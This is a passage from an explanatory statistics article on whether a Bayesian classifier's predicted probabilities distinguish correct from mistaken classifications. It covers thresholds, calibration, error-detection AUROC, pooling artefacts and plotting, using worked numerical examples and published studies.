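# Do a Bayesian Network's Predicted Probabilities Distinguish Correct from Mistaken Classifications?

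## What does a Bayesian network's predicted probability say?

A Bayesian classifier is a statistical model that sorts cases into classes, such as benign and malignant tumours, and gives a probability for each answer. A doctor or an astronomer might use that probability to judge which answers are likely to be wrong, trusting an answer at 99% more than one at 55%. This helps only if mistakes tend to get lower probabilities than correct answers, and a model may give equally high probabilities to both. Running the model on cases with known labels shows whether the probabilities of its right and wrong answers differ. Interpreting that comparison requires knowing what the probability means and how the model calculates it.

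### Two models with one name

The term "Bayesian network" covers two different models. In the older sense it means a graph whose nodes stand for variables, for instance a patient's sex, a blood value and a disease. Arrows run from some variables to others that depend on them, and they never form a loop. Each node has a table of conditional probabilities, which lists how probable each of its values is for every combination of values of its parents, the nodes whose arrows point to it. Jospin, Laga and colleagues (2020), in *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks*, give the rule that ties the tables together. The probability of a complete set of values is the product of the table entries:

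p(v₁, …, vₙ) = ∏ p(vᵢ | parents(vᵢ))

From this product, Bayes' rule yields the probability of any unobserved variable given the observed ones.

In *Construction of a Bayesian network-based risk prediction model for hepatocellular carcinoma*, Ma, Song and Yang (2026) built a Bayesian network to predict liver cancer in people with cirrhosis. They used the hospital records of 1,204 patients, 76 of whom later developed the cancer, and the final network has 15 nodes and 17 arrows. For a patient with hepatitis B, low antithrombin III (a protein that restrains clotting) and high cholesterol, C-reactive protein and squamous cell carcinoma antigen, the network gives a 52.1% probability of cancer. If those four blood values are normal, the probability drops to 7.5%. "Bayesian" here refers to inferring unobserved variables from observed ones. The researchers estimated each probability in the network's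 tables as a single number by maximum likelihood (roughly, from frequencies in the records), so the 52.1% doesn't account for possible error in those estimates.

In physics and some other applied fields, "Bayesian network" also means a neural network with uncertain weights. Bollweg, Haußmann and colleagues (2020), in *Deep-learning jets with uncertainties and more*, use the term for neural networks they train to recognise the sprays of particles, or jets, that top quarks leave in a collider. *Loop Amplitudes from Precision Networks* (2022), also from particle physics, has a section headed "Bayesian network" that describes a neural network with distributions over its weights. In medicine, *An Efficient Confidence Measure-Based Evaluation Metric for Breast Cancer Screening* (2020) uses the term for an image classifier with uncertain weights. A literature search therefore turns up both models,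 sometimes in one paper. Jospin and colleagues, for example, draw graphs that they call Bayesian belief networks to set out the assumptions behind their neural networks.

The names "graphical Bayesian network" and "Bayesian neural network" avoid the ambiguity. Most of the experiments on whether a low probability indicates a mistake used Bayesian neural networks, whose probabilities need more explanation.

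### Averaging over the weights

An ordinary neural network turns an input into an output by way of many adjustable numbers, its weights, and training settles on one value for each. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over the weights instead. The distribution before training is the prior, p(w). The training data D then shift probability towards those weight settings under which the observed labels were likely, and the result is the posterior:

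p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w)

For a new input x, the probability of a class y is an average over the posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

In words: compute the class probability under every possible setting of the weights, and let each setting count in proportion to its posterior probability. Nobody can evaluate this integral exactly for a network of realistic size. In practice one draws S weight settings w₁, …, w_S from the posterior, or from something that stands in for it, runs the input through the network once with each, and takes the mean:

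p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/S) Σ p(y | x, wₛ)

With two classes, the mean for the positive class is a single number p, the predictive probability. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) note that averaging the networks' raw outputs before converting them to probabilities leads to different confidence and calibration than averaging the probabilities.

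How large S must be has to be found by experiment. Bollweg and colleagues found that 100 draws gave stable results for their jet classifier. Thummel, Bose and colleagues also used 100 draws in *Classifying Modified Gravity and Dark Energy Theories with Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024). Their network assigns each simulated measurement of how matter clumps in the universe to one of five classes, including the standard cosmological model and several rivals. When they repeated the sampling, the network's overall accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. The breast cancer study drew 1,000 networks.

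The mean probability does not show how much the sampled networks disagree. If five sampled weight settings give a tumour probabilities of malignancy of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40, the mean is 0.70, the same as if all five had given 0.70. Bollweg and colleagues note that a 60% probability that a jet is signal may be useful to a physicist if the error bar is ±1%, but is useless if it is ±30%. They therefore report the standard deviation of the sampled probabilities next to the mean. It is about 0.21 for the five disagreeing networks above, and zero when all five agree. In their experiments, the standard deviation for jets with a mean between 0.45 and 0.55 fell from 16% to 12% when the number of training jets rose from 100,000 to 1.2 million. The networks agreed more closely with more data, but the mean probability for jets in that band was still near one half. A p near one half and a wide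 spread around p are therefore two separate possible warning signs, and other measures such as entropy and mutual information combine them in different ways.

### Stand-ins for the posterior

The posterior of a large neural network has no usable formula, so nearly every "Bayesian" result in this field uses a substitute for it, and four substitutes are common.

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, which keeps the network from relying too heavily on any of them. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) showed in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that training with dropout can be interpreted as approximate Bayesian inference. In Monte Carlo dropout, the user leaves dropout on at prediction time, runs the input through the network many times and averages the outputs. Variational inference uses a simple family of distributions, often an independent bell curve for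 each weight, and adjusts the centres and widths until the result is as close as possible to the true posterior. Having a centre and a width for each weight doubles the number of quantities to train.

The Laplace approximation fits a bell curve around the weights of an ordinarily trained network. The curve's width depends on how sharply the training loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Many users apply the method to the last layer only. Deep ensembles, the crudest of the four methods, average the predictions of several networks, commonly five, trained from different random starting points. Their inventors presented them as a non-Bayesian method, but later researchers have argued that an ensemble approximates the posterior average.

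Deep ensembles perform best, despite being a crude method. Gillis and Trappenberg call them the gold standard and report that the approximate Bayesian methods have consistently lagged behind them in benchmarks. The usual explanation is that the posterior of a big network has many separate peaks. Variational inference and dropout explore the area around only one peak, so they miss the disagreement between distant solutions and understate the uncertainty, whereas ensemble members land on different peaks. The ensembles' lead is smaller than it first looked, since it narrows once the individual members are well calibrated, and an ensemble of five takes five times as much computation to train. Still, if a Bayesian neural network gives its mistakes high probabilities, the approximation may be at fault, and a better approximation of the same posterior might do better.

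Averaging does not reliably make a classifier more accurate either. In the breast cancer study, the class with the higher average probability was correct exactly as often as a single ordinary network's answer. Barton, Sahlén and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties*, tested classifiers for 4MOST, a survey instrument that will record up to 40 million spectra of stars and galaxies in its first five years. An ordinary network correctly classified 91.5% of real spectra from an earlier survey and 92.8% of simulated 4MOST spectra. Monte Carlo dropout raised these figures to 92.6% and 93.9%, but the variational networks confused classes more often than the ordinary network did. At dropout's 6.1% error rate on the simulated spectra, classifying 40 million spectra would produce about 2.4 million mistakes. This is only an order-of-magnitude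 estimate, because the researchers balanced the classes in their test data and the classes in the real survey will not be balanced. Astronomers cannot recheck 40 million spectra by eye, so a probability that identified the doubtful ones would be useful.

### From a probability to a decision

A threshold t turns a probability p into a classification. Cases with p at or above t count as positive, and the rest count as negative. Comparing the classification with the truth gives four possible outcomes, shown here with the confidence for each. Confidence is the probability that the model gives to the class it predicts.

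| Decision | Case is truly positive | Case is truly negative | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (p ≥ t) | True positive | False positive | p |
| Negative (p < t) | False negative | True negative | 1 − p |

With a threshold of 0.5, confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p, so it never falls below 0.5. A low p can therefore mean high confidence, as when a tumour with p = 0.03 is classified as negative with confidence 0.97.

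In medicine the threshold is seldom 0.5, because one kind of mistake usually does more harm than the other. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Doctors can use it to choose between conservative and advanced surgery, and a common recommendation is to choose advanced surgery when the probability is at least 10%. This threshold means accepting up to nine advanced surgeries for benign tumours for every one that treats a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries have suggested that reasonable thresholds lie between 5% and 40%. At the 10% threshold, a woman with p = 0.15 is classified as positive, and the confidence of that classification is 0.15. The positive label means only that cancer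 is likely enough to act on, so doctors who use this threshold can expect many positives with low confidence.

Ma and colleagues set the threshold of their liver cancer graph at 0.052, the value that maximised the sum of sensitivity (the share of cancers the model flags) and specificity (the share of cancer-free patients it clears). Van Calster and colleagues advise against this procedure because it gives equal weight to a missed cancer and a false alarm, however doctors would weigh them.

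The liver study also shows why readers need to know which threshold each figure comes from. It reports a sensitivity of 0.836, a specificity of 0.744 and an accuracy of 0.940. About 6% of patients had cancer, so that sensitivity and specificity imply an accuracy of about 0.75. The 0.940 must come from another threshold, presumably 0.5, and classifying every patient as cancer-free would give nearly the same accuracy. Changing the threshold moves cases between the four outcomes without changing any p, so any comparison of probabilities across those outcomes holds for one threshold only.

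With more than two classes, the usual rule is to pick the class with the highest average probability. Thummel and colleagues also require that probability to be at least 50%, and they count a case as not classified if no class reaches 50%.

### Calibration and separation

Calibration and separation are easily confused properties of confidence. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the frequency of correct answers. If a network is well calibrated, about 80% of its answers with confidence 0.8 are right. Separation is the degree to which correct answers receive higher confidence than mistaken ones.

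Most neural classifiers end with a softmax, which forces the outputs to be positive and add up to one, so they look like probabilities whatever the network has learned. Barton and colleagues point out that only a low calibration error justifies treating them as probabilities. Thummel and colleagues measured this error for their cosmological classifier. They grouped its averaged outputs into bins, compared the mean output in each bin with the observed frequency of the class, and found an average gap of 1.1%, with no class above 2%. An output of 0.7 from that network can therefore be read as a 70% probability on simulated data like those it trained on.

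A result like this does not show whether the probabilities separate correct classifications from mistaken ones. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) gives the example of ten cases that all have a confidence of 0.7, seven of them classified correctly. The calibration is perfect, but the three mistakes have the same confidence as the seven correct classifications. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that on some of its datasets, an AI system's confidence in its right answers overlapped heavily with its confidence in its wrong ones. Probabilities can also separate cases well but be poorly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues observe that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would not change how they rank patients, but would give a woman almost certain to have cancer a probability below 1%.

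The standard measure of separation is the error-detection AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) explains it as the share of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about mistakes, and 1 means that every correct answer has higher confidence than every mistake. The ten cases at 0.7 score 0.5 because every pair is a tie.

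Medical papers also report an AUROC, but usually a different kind. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91 in a test on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. This means that a random woman with a malignant tumour had a 0.91 chance of getting a higher p than a random woman with a benign one. The error-detection AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones, so the 0.91 cannot be used in its place. To calculate the error-detection AUROC for ADNEX, one would have to fix a threshold, sort the 894 women into the four outcomes and compare the confidence of the answers in each.

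## How should the four kinds of outcome be compared?

Sorting a test set into true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives gives six pairs of groups to compare. The most obvious comparison, between true positives and false negatives, is uninformative because the threshold guarantees its result. With a threshold of 0.5, the model catches the patients with the disease whose p is at least 0.5 and misses those whose p is lower. The patients it catches therefore always have a higher p than those it misses, even if the model draws p at random. Comparing false positives with true negatives has the same problem, since every case in both groups is truly negative and only the threshold divides them.

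Two comparisons avoid this, because both of their groups lie on the same side of the threshold:

- True positives against false positives: among the cases the model classifies as positive, do the right ones have a higher p?
- True negatives against false negatives: among the cases it classifies as negative, do the right ones have a lower p?

These comparisons also fit what a user knows. A doctor reading a result sees the predicted class and its probability, but not the true class. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) makes a similar argument about calibration. A patient who hears "disease D, probability 0.6" wants to know how often the diagnosis is right among patients given that same diagnosis and probability, not among everyone given a probability of 0.6 for any disease.

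*Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) gives two bounds on the probability that a classifier assigns to the true class. If this probability is above 1/2, the answer must be right. If it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, the answer must be wrong. With two classes, both bounds equal 1/2, so the true-class probability separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, however bad the model is. Corbière and colleagues see this as a reason to want the true-class probability, and they train a second network to estimate it because the true class is unknown when the model is in use. But computing the true-class probability directly requires the correct label, so its perfect separation on a test set is no evidence that the model's own confidence reveals mistakes.

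### A worked example

Take 1,000 cases to which a model gives only four different values of p.

| p | Cases | Truly positive | Truly negative | Decision at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 500 | 25 | 475 | Negative |
| 0.3 | 200 | 60 | 140 | Negative |
| 0.6 | 200 | 120 | 80 | Positive |
| 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 10 | Positive |

The model is perfectly calibrated because 25 of 500 is 5%, 60 of 200 is 30%, and so on. Adding up the rows on each side of the threshold gives the counts for the four outcomes.

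| Outcome | Cases | Mean p | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | 210 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| False positive | 90 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| False negative | 85 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| True negative | 615 | 0.11 | 0.89 |

The threshold creates the largest differences in mean p. True positives average 0.50 higher than false negatives, but only 0.10 higher than false positives.

The AUROC for the predicted positives is the share of pairs of a true positive and a false positive in which the true positive has the higher p, with ties counted as half. There are 210 × 90 = 18,900 such pairs. The true positive has the higher p in 90 × 80 = 7,200 of them, where it has 0.9 and the false positive has 0.6. The two are equal in 120 × 80 + 90 × 10 = 10,500 pairs. The AUROC is therefore (7,200 + 5,250) / 18,900, or 0.66.

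Among the predicted negatives, there are 615 × 85 = 52,275 pairs of one true negative and one false negative. The true negative has the lower p in 475 × 60 = 28,500 pairs, and the two tie in 475 × 25 + 140 × 60 = 20,275. Counting each tie as half gives (28,500 + 10,137.5) / 52,275, or 0.74.

Comparing the p of true positives with the p of false negatives gives an AUROC of 1. A reader who saw only that figure would think p perfectly distinguishes the model's mistakes from its correct classifications, but its actual performance is closer to chance than to perfect.

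### What pooling does

A common shortcut is to ignore the predicted class, put all right answers in one group and all wrong answers in another, and compare the confidence of the two groups. Psychologists do this when they test whether people know when they are right. For example, *Response Time as a Proxy for Decision Confidence* (Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau, 2026) regroups a table of stimuli and responses into correct and incorrect answers. The curve drawn from these two groups is called a type 2 ROC, and the area under it is the pooled error-detection AUROC.

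In the worked example, the pooled value (0.765) is higher than the values for both predicted positives (0.66) and predicted negatives (0.74). Breaking the pool into the pairs it contains explains this seemingly odd result.

| Right answer | Wrong answer | Pairs | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | False positive | 18,900 | 0.66 |
| True negative | False negative | 52,275 | 0.74 |
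| True negative | False positive | 55,350 | 0.97 |
| True positive | False negative | 17,850 | 0.30 |
| All right answers | All wrong answers | 144,375 | 0.765 |

The largest group of pairs matches true negatives with false positives, and it has by far the highest AUROC. Positives are the rarer class (295 of 1,000), so the model gives most of its negative answers with a confidence of 0.95 and most of its positive answers with 0.6. Negative answers are also right more often (88% of the time, compared with 70% for positive answers). Much of the pooled AUROC therefore reflects the difference between positive and negative answers, and the user already knows which kind of answer they have.

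In a more extreme example, a model gives p = 0.6 to 200 cases, of which 120 are positive, and p = 0.02 to another 800, of which 16 are positive. It is again perfectly calibrated. All its positive answers have the same confidence, and so do all its negative answers, so the AUROC within each predicted class is 0.5. The pooled AUROC is 0.85, which looks respectable even though the model's confidence adds no information beyond the predicted class.

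The pooled AUROC is useful if a clinic can recheck 200 of 1,000 results and doesn't care which label they have, because it describes the ranking of all 1,000. But a doctor can't use it to judge whether the p of a particular positive result warrants a second look. The average of the two within-class AUROCs, each weighted by its number of pairs, is a single figure that compares results only within each class. It is 0.72 in the worked example and 0.5 in the extreme one.

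Real data can be much more lopsided than these examples. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested two ordinary neural networks that look for 12 findings, such as an enlarged heart, in chest X-rays. They analysed each network's flagged and unflagged findings separately. At the hospital that supplied the training data, one network flagged 9,296 findings, 5,908 of them wrongly, and left 120,640 unflagged, missing 4,092 real ones. If they had pooled these decisions, about 57% of all pairs would have matched a true negative with a false positive. Fewer than 2% would have matched a right flag with a wrong one, which is the comparison that matters to a radiologist looking at a flag. Analysed separately, that network's flags had an AUROC of 0.65 at the training hospital, and 0.61 and 0.69 at two other hospitals.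 For unflagged findings, the values ranged from 0.70 to 0.84.

Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, found a similar asymmetry in a Bayesian neural network. Their network used Monte Carlo dropout to look for diabetic eye disease in 53,576 test photographs, about 73% of which showed none. Across all the images, the sampled probabilities spread more widely for wrong answers than for right ones. But this spread varied much more among images with a low probability of disease than among those with a high one. A histogram that pools all the images from such a network therefore mixes two groups that behave differently.

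Pooling over different tasks can mislead in the same way. Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether a heatmap of the image regions behind a flag could reveal wrong flags, by measuring how strongly the heatmap concentrated on the chest. With all 12 findings pooled, this score had an AUROC of 0.48 at the training hospital and 0.62 at a Vietnamese site, so it appeared more informative at the second site. Within single findings, the median AUROC was 0.51 at the training hospital and 0.53 at the Vietnamese site. Most of the apparent change came from differences between the sites in which findings the network flagged and how often each kind of flag was wrong.

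A second imbalance, between right and wrong answers, also matters. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) warns that when right answers far outnumber mistakes, the AUROC can be close to 1 even if errors are badly ranked. For example, Corbière and colleagues tested a small network that reads handwritten digits, and its confidence had an error-detection AUROC of 0.97. The area under the precision-recall curve for errors, which is roughly the average share of real mistakes among flagged answers, was only 0.38. Only a small fraction of the right answers had low confidence, but there were so many right answers that these outnumbered the mistakes flagged with them.

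### Thresholds other than 0.5

The same artefact occurs at whatever threshold is used. At the 10% threshold that doctors often use for the ovarian tumour model ADNEX, every true positive has p of at least 0.1 and every false negative has p below 0.1, again by definition. The same comparisons remain useful, but their results depend on the threshold, as the 1,000-case example shows at three thresholds.

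| Threshold | True positives | False positives | False negatives | True negatives | AUROC, predicted positives | AUROC, predicted negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 270 | 230 | 25 | 475 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 210 | 90 | 85 | 615 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| 0.75 | 90 | 10 | 205 | 695 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

At a threshold of 0.25, the predicted positives include cases with p values of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, so p could distinguish among them, but the predicted negatives all have a p of 0.05. At a threshold of 0.75, p could distinguish among the predicted negatives but not the predicted positives.

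*Enhancing Disruption Prediction through Bayesian Neural Network in KSTAR* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a Bayesian neural network that warns of disruptions, the sudden collapses of the hot plasma in a fusion device. Raising the alarm threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 increased the share of alarms that were right from 0.819 to 0.960, but reduced the share of disruptions caught from 0.878 to 0.830. For every 1,000 disruptive cases, false alarms fell from about 194 to 35, and true alarms from 878 to 830. So roughly 82% of the original false alarms had a p between 0.5 and 0.75, compared with 5 or 6% of the true alarms. This is strong separation, though the researchers tuned the threshold on test data, which probably makes the result look better than it is. The 35 remaining false alarms are the confident ones, so anyone who examined only the alarms above 0.75 would judge the same network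 less favorably.

Many programs compute confidence as the larger of p and 1 − p, which is correct only at a threshold of 0.5. In the example with a threshold of 0.25, a case with p = 0.3 is classified as positive but given a confidence of 0.7. It therefore ranks above a predicted positive with p = 0.6, although it is much less likely to be correct. This coding mistake alone lowers the AUROC among predicted positives from 0.74 to 0.55.

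Chapagai and colleagues, who tuned a separate threshold for each class of their networks, measured confidence as the distance between p and the threshold t on the log-odds scale:

m = | log(p / (1 − p)) − log(t / (1 − t)) |

Within one predicted class, the log-odds distance ranks cases in the same order as the probability of that class, so both give the same AUROC. The pooled AUROC can differ. At a threshold of 0.25, it is 0.85 with the probability of the predicted class and 0.84 with the log-odds distance. The difference is small here, but it can grow when the threshold is very low, because the two measures then rank weak positives differently relative to weak negatives.

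Psychologists have found the same dependence in people. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) cites a proof that the area under the type 2 ROC depends on how well a person does the task and on their criterion for choosing one answer over the other. Two people with equal insight into their own errors can therefore get different scores.

Replacing the model has a similar effect. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that changing the classifier, for instance by adding dropout, also changes which cases it gets wrong, so each method is scored on a different set of mistakes. A method that makes the classifier worse may add mistakes that are easy to spot, which raises its AUROC. Anyone comparing a Bayesian neural network with an ordinary one should therefore report each network's accuracy next to its AUROC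 and fix the thresholds before seeing the test cases.

### Drawing the plots

The most useful figure has two panels, one for predicted positives and one for predicted negatives, with correct and mistaken classifications overlaid in each. A single panel with all four groups encourages readers to compare predicted positives with predicted negatives, whose probabilities necessarily differ because the threshold separates them.

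Histograms are the safest start. Each panel needs two versions. One scales the right and wrong answers to the same total area, so that a small group of mistakes stays visible and the reader can compare shapes. The other uses raw counts, which show how often answers at a given confidence are wrong. In the worked example, 29% of the false negatives have p = 0.05. This looks alarming in the scaled version, but the raw counts show only 25 missed positives among the 500 cases with that probability.

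Katehara, Beauxis-Aussalet and Alsallakh (2017), in *Prediction Scores as a Window into Classifier Behavior*, describe a program that draws such histograms for each class, with true positives, false positives and false negatives in different colours. They advise leaving out true negatives with scores near zero, because these would dominate the chart. This works when looking for borderline cases, but a test of the predicted negatives needs those true negatives for comparison with the false negatives. Scaling the groups to equal area keeps the true negatives from dominating without discarding data.

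Katehara and colleagues applied several classifiers to 10,992 handwritten digits, and their results show why the shape of the histogram matters. One classifier was naive Bayes, the simplest Bayesian network, in which the class is the only parent of every feature. For the digit 5, false positives dominated the bar with the highest scores. They attributed this to naive Bayes ignoring the dependence between the positions of the points in a digit. A nearest-neighbour classifier, by contrast, made very few mistakes at high scores.

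Density curves are smoothed histograms. They look tidier, but smoothing spreads some cases past p = 1 or across the threshold, where no case in the group can lie, and flattens the peak near 1 that confident mistakes produce. Cumulative curves need no bins or smoothing. They show the share of each group at or above each value of p. In the worked example, 43% of true positives and 11% of false positives have p of at least 0.9, so the curves are 32 percentage points apart there. If many probabilities are close to 0 or 1, a log-odds axis helps by separating values such as 0.99 and 0.9999, which nearly overlap on an ordinary axis.

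Means, medians and box plots leave out too much to be used alone. The false negatives in the example have a mean p of 0.23, a value that no case has. The mean obscures the 25 missed positives at 0.05, which have as much confidence as any right answer, so a search for low-confidence answers would not find them. True and false positives both have a median of 0.6, so the medians show no difference between them. A box plot of the false positives would shrink to a line at 0.6, and the ten mistakes at 0.9 would appear as a single outlying dot, or not at all if the software hides outliers.

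*Bayesian Bilinear Neural Network for Predicting the Mid-price Dynamics* (Magris, Shabani and Iosifidis, 2022) reports enough detail to compare what different summaries of confidence reveal. Its network predicts whether a share price will rise, fall or stay put. Mean confidence was 0.55 for right answers and 0.52 for wrong ones. Confidence ranged from 0.335 to 1.000 in both groups, so at least one mistake was made with complete confidence. The means and ranges don't show how many mistakes were made with such high confidence, but the cumulative curves do. Between 7% and 9% of answers had a confidence above 0.9, and the curves for right and wrong answers were never more than nine percentage points apart.

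### More than two classes

With K classes, the method compares the confidence of right and wrong answers within each predicted class. Each case enters exactly one of the K comparisons. False negatives need no separate comparison, because a missed member of one class is a false positive of another. Averaging the K results, weighted by their numbers of pairs, again gives a single figure.

The alternative is to treat each class as "this class or any other" and define four outcomes for each. This counts every mistake twice, once under the class the model chose and once under the true class. It also brings back the earlier problem, because comparing one class's true positives with its false negatives means comparing true-class probabilities. With more than two classes, these probabilities no longer separate correct from mistaken classifications perfectly, but Corbière and colleagues' bounds still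 guarantee most of the separation. With three classes, only true-class probabilities between 1/3 and 1/2 can belong to either group. For example, when the true class has a probability of 0.40, the classification is correct if the other two classes have 0.35 and 0.25, but mistaken if they have 0.45 and 0.15.

Some published figures mix the two quantities. *CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification* (2026) plots retinal scans with the highest probability on the horizontal axis and the true-class probability on the vertical axis. Right answers must lie on the diagonal because their predicted class is the true class, so the distance of the mistakes from the diagonal doesn't show whether confidence reveals them. That depends on the highest probability, which ranges from about 0.4 to 0.98 for right answers. A group of mistakes lies between 0.5 and 0.8, well inside that range.

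Splitting the results by predicted class can change the conclusion about a model. In Magris and colleagues' test data, 67% of the prices did not move. When the network correctly predicted a rise or a fall, its probability for that class was often close to 1. When it correctly predicted no movement, the probability was usually around 0.5, and the distribution was almost the same when that prediction was wrong. Confidence therefore barely distinguished correct from mistaken predictions of no movement, the class the network predicted most often. The pooled means of 0.55 and 0.52 don't show where the small difference between them came from.

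This comparison is less reliable for rare classes. Chapagai and colleagues computed an AUROC for a finding at a hospital only when there were at least 20 right and 20 wrong flags, and even then most of their confidence intervals were about 0.2 wide. For classes below that minimum, it is more honest to plot the individual mistakes as points than to draw a curve through them.

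## If the probabilities are calibrated, do right and wrong answers separate?

Calibrated probabilities do not necessarily separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its error-detection AUROC is 0.5, like that of the ten cases at 0.7. A developer can put any classifier in this state by replacing each confidence with the model's overall accuracy. Oberman, Finlay and colleagues (2019) use this case in *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* to explain why a calibration error of zero is not necessarily good.

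*Beyond ECE* (2026) describes the opposite extreme, a model that assigns confidence 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one. This model also has zero calibration error, and its error-detection AUROC is 1. A calibrated model's AUROC depends on its accuracy and on how widely its confidences spread.

### Why the two distributions overlap

Let C be the confidence of a randomly chosen answer, g(c) the density of C, and a the model's accuracy. Calibration means that a share c of the answers with confidence c are right, so the average confidence equals a. Right answers with confidence c make up c·g(c) of all answers, and mistakes with that confidence make up (1 − c)·g(c). Dividing each by the total share of right or wrong answers gives the two densities:

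density among right answers = c·g(c) / a

density among mistakes = (1 − c)·g(c) / (1 − a)

Both formulas give positive values wherever the model uses a confidence strictly between 0 and 1, so the distributions for right and wrong answers must overlap there. *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) gives the same pair of formulas for the two true classes, and its main application is to borrowers who default and borrowers who repay.

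The ratio of the first density to the second is [c/(1 − c)] · [(1 − a)/a]. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) proves this relation for positive and negative cases. The ratio equals 1 when the confidence c equals the model's accuracy a, so confidences above a are relatively more common among right answers, and confidences below a among mistakes. The 1,000-case example, with an accuracy of 0.825, follows this pattern.

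| Confidence | Right answers | Mistakes | Share of all right answers | Share of all mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 475 | 25 | 58% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 90 | 10 | 11% | 6% |
| 0.7 | 140 | 60 | 17% | 34% |
| 0.6 | 120 | 80 | 15% | 46% |

Calibration requires the 25 mistakes at 0.95. If a model gives 500 answers a confidence of 0.95 and far fewer than 25 are wrong, its confidence was too low. A calibrated survey classifier that gave a million answers a confidence of 0.99 would get about 10,000 of them wrong.

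### From spread to AUROC

The two densities also determine the AUROC. Draw one right answer and one mistake at random, and call their confidences C⁺ and C⁻. Because ties count half, the AUROC exceeds 1/2 by half the difference between P(C⁺ > C⁻) and P(C⁺ < C⁻). Now let C and C′ be the confidences of two answers drawn independently from all answers, right or wrong. Substituting the densities gives

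AUROC − 1/2 = E[sign(C − C′) · C(1 − C′)] / (2a(1 − a))

where the sign is 1, −1 or 0. C and C′ have the same distribution, so swapping them leaves the expectation unchanged. Averaging the original and the swapped version replaces C(1 − C′) with half of C(1 − C′) − C′(1 − C), which simplifies to half of C − C′. A number multiplied by its own sign is its absolute value, so

AUROC = 1/2 + E|C − C′| / (4a(1 − a))

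E|C − C′| is the average distance between the confidences of two random answers. It is zero for the model that always gives 0.8, and it can't be negative, so ranking a calibrated model's answers by confidence never separates right from wrong ones worse than chance.

In the 1,000-case example, the average distance is 0.153 and 4a(1 − a) is 0.5775. The formula gives 0.5 + 0.153/0.5775, or 0.765, the same value found earlier by counting pairs. It also gives the correct values within each predicted class (0.66 and 0.74) if a and the average distance are computed from that class alone. The formula works within each class because a calibrated p makes confidence calibrated among positive and negative answers separately. Confidence that is calibrated over all answers may not be calibrated within each class. For example, if positive answers with confidence 0.8 are right 70% of the time and an equal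 number of negative answers with confidence 0.8 are right 90% of the time, confidence is calibrated for the two groups combined but not for either one.

Simulations confirm how much the spread matters. In *Risk prediction for individual patients*, Van Dalen (2026) gave 100,000 simulated people risk scores from six distributions and used each score as the exact probability that the person would have an event. In one set of runs, the scores lay between 0.5 and 1, like the confidence of a two-class model. If an event stands for a right answer, these runs show what perfectly calibrated classifiers can achieve. The accuracies below are the means of the score distributions.

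| Distribution of confidence between 0.5 and 1 | Accuracy | Error-detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve around 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Two humps | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Even | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Concentrated near 0.5 and 1 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Falling steadily towards 1 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Rising steadily towards 1 | 0.83 | 0.74 |

The first four models have the same accuracy and the same perfect calibration, but their AUROCs range from 0.61 to 0.79.

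Van Dalen concludes that researchers should judge tools for estimating individual risk mainly by calibration, which is reasonable advice for a doctor who wants to tell a patient an accurate percentage. But Van Dalen goes too far in arguing that a calibrated score for a normally distributed risk can never exceed an AUROC of 0.67, and that tools scoring higher must be less accurate. The 0.67 comes from the bell curve in the simulation, whose standard deviation was about 0.15. By the formula, a standard deviation of 0.2 would give about 0.73. A model with better information about each patient can spread its probabilities more widely and remain calibrated.

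The formula uses the confidences and the accuracy. Under calibration, the accuracy equals the mean confidence, so we can compute the AUROC that a model's confidences imply without any labels. Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2019), in *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters*, made the equivalent calculation for a model that predicts death after traumatic brain injury. They fitted it to 1,716 patients in European hospitals and applied it to 3,135 patients elsewhere. Its predictions for the new patients implied an AUROC of 0.83 for telling deaths from survivals. After the researchers adjusted the predictions to the deaths that occurred, the implied value fell to 0.78, which shows that the original probabilities had overstated how well the model could separate the two groups.

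The same check works for error detection. If the observed AUROC differs from the implied one by more than chance would explain, the confidences are miscalibrated. Agreement doesn't prove they are calibrated, since a model can be overconfident in one range and underconfident in another and still have the implied AUROC.

### The highest AUROC a calibrated model can reach

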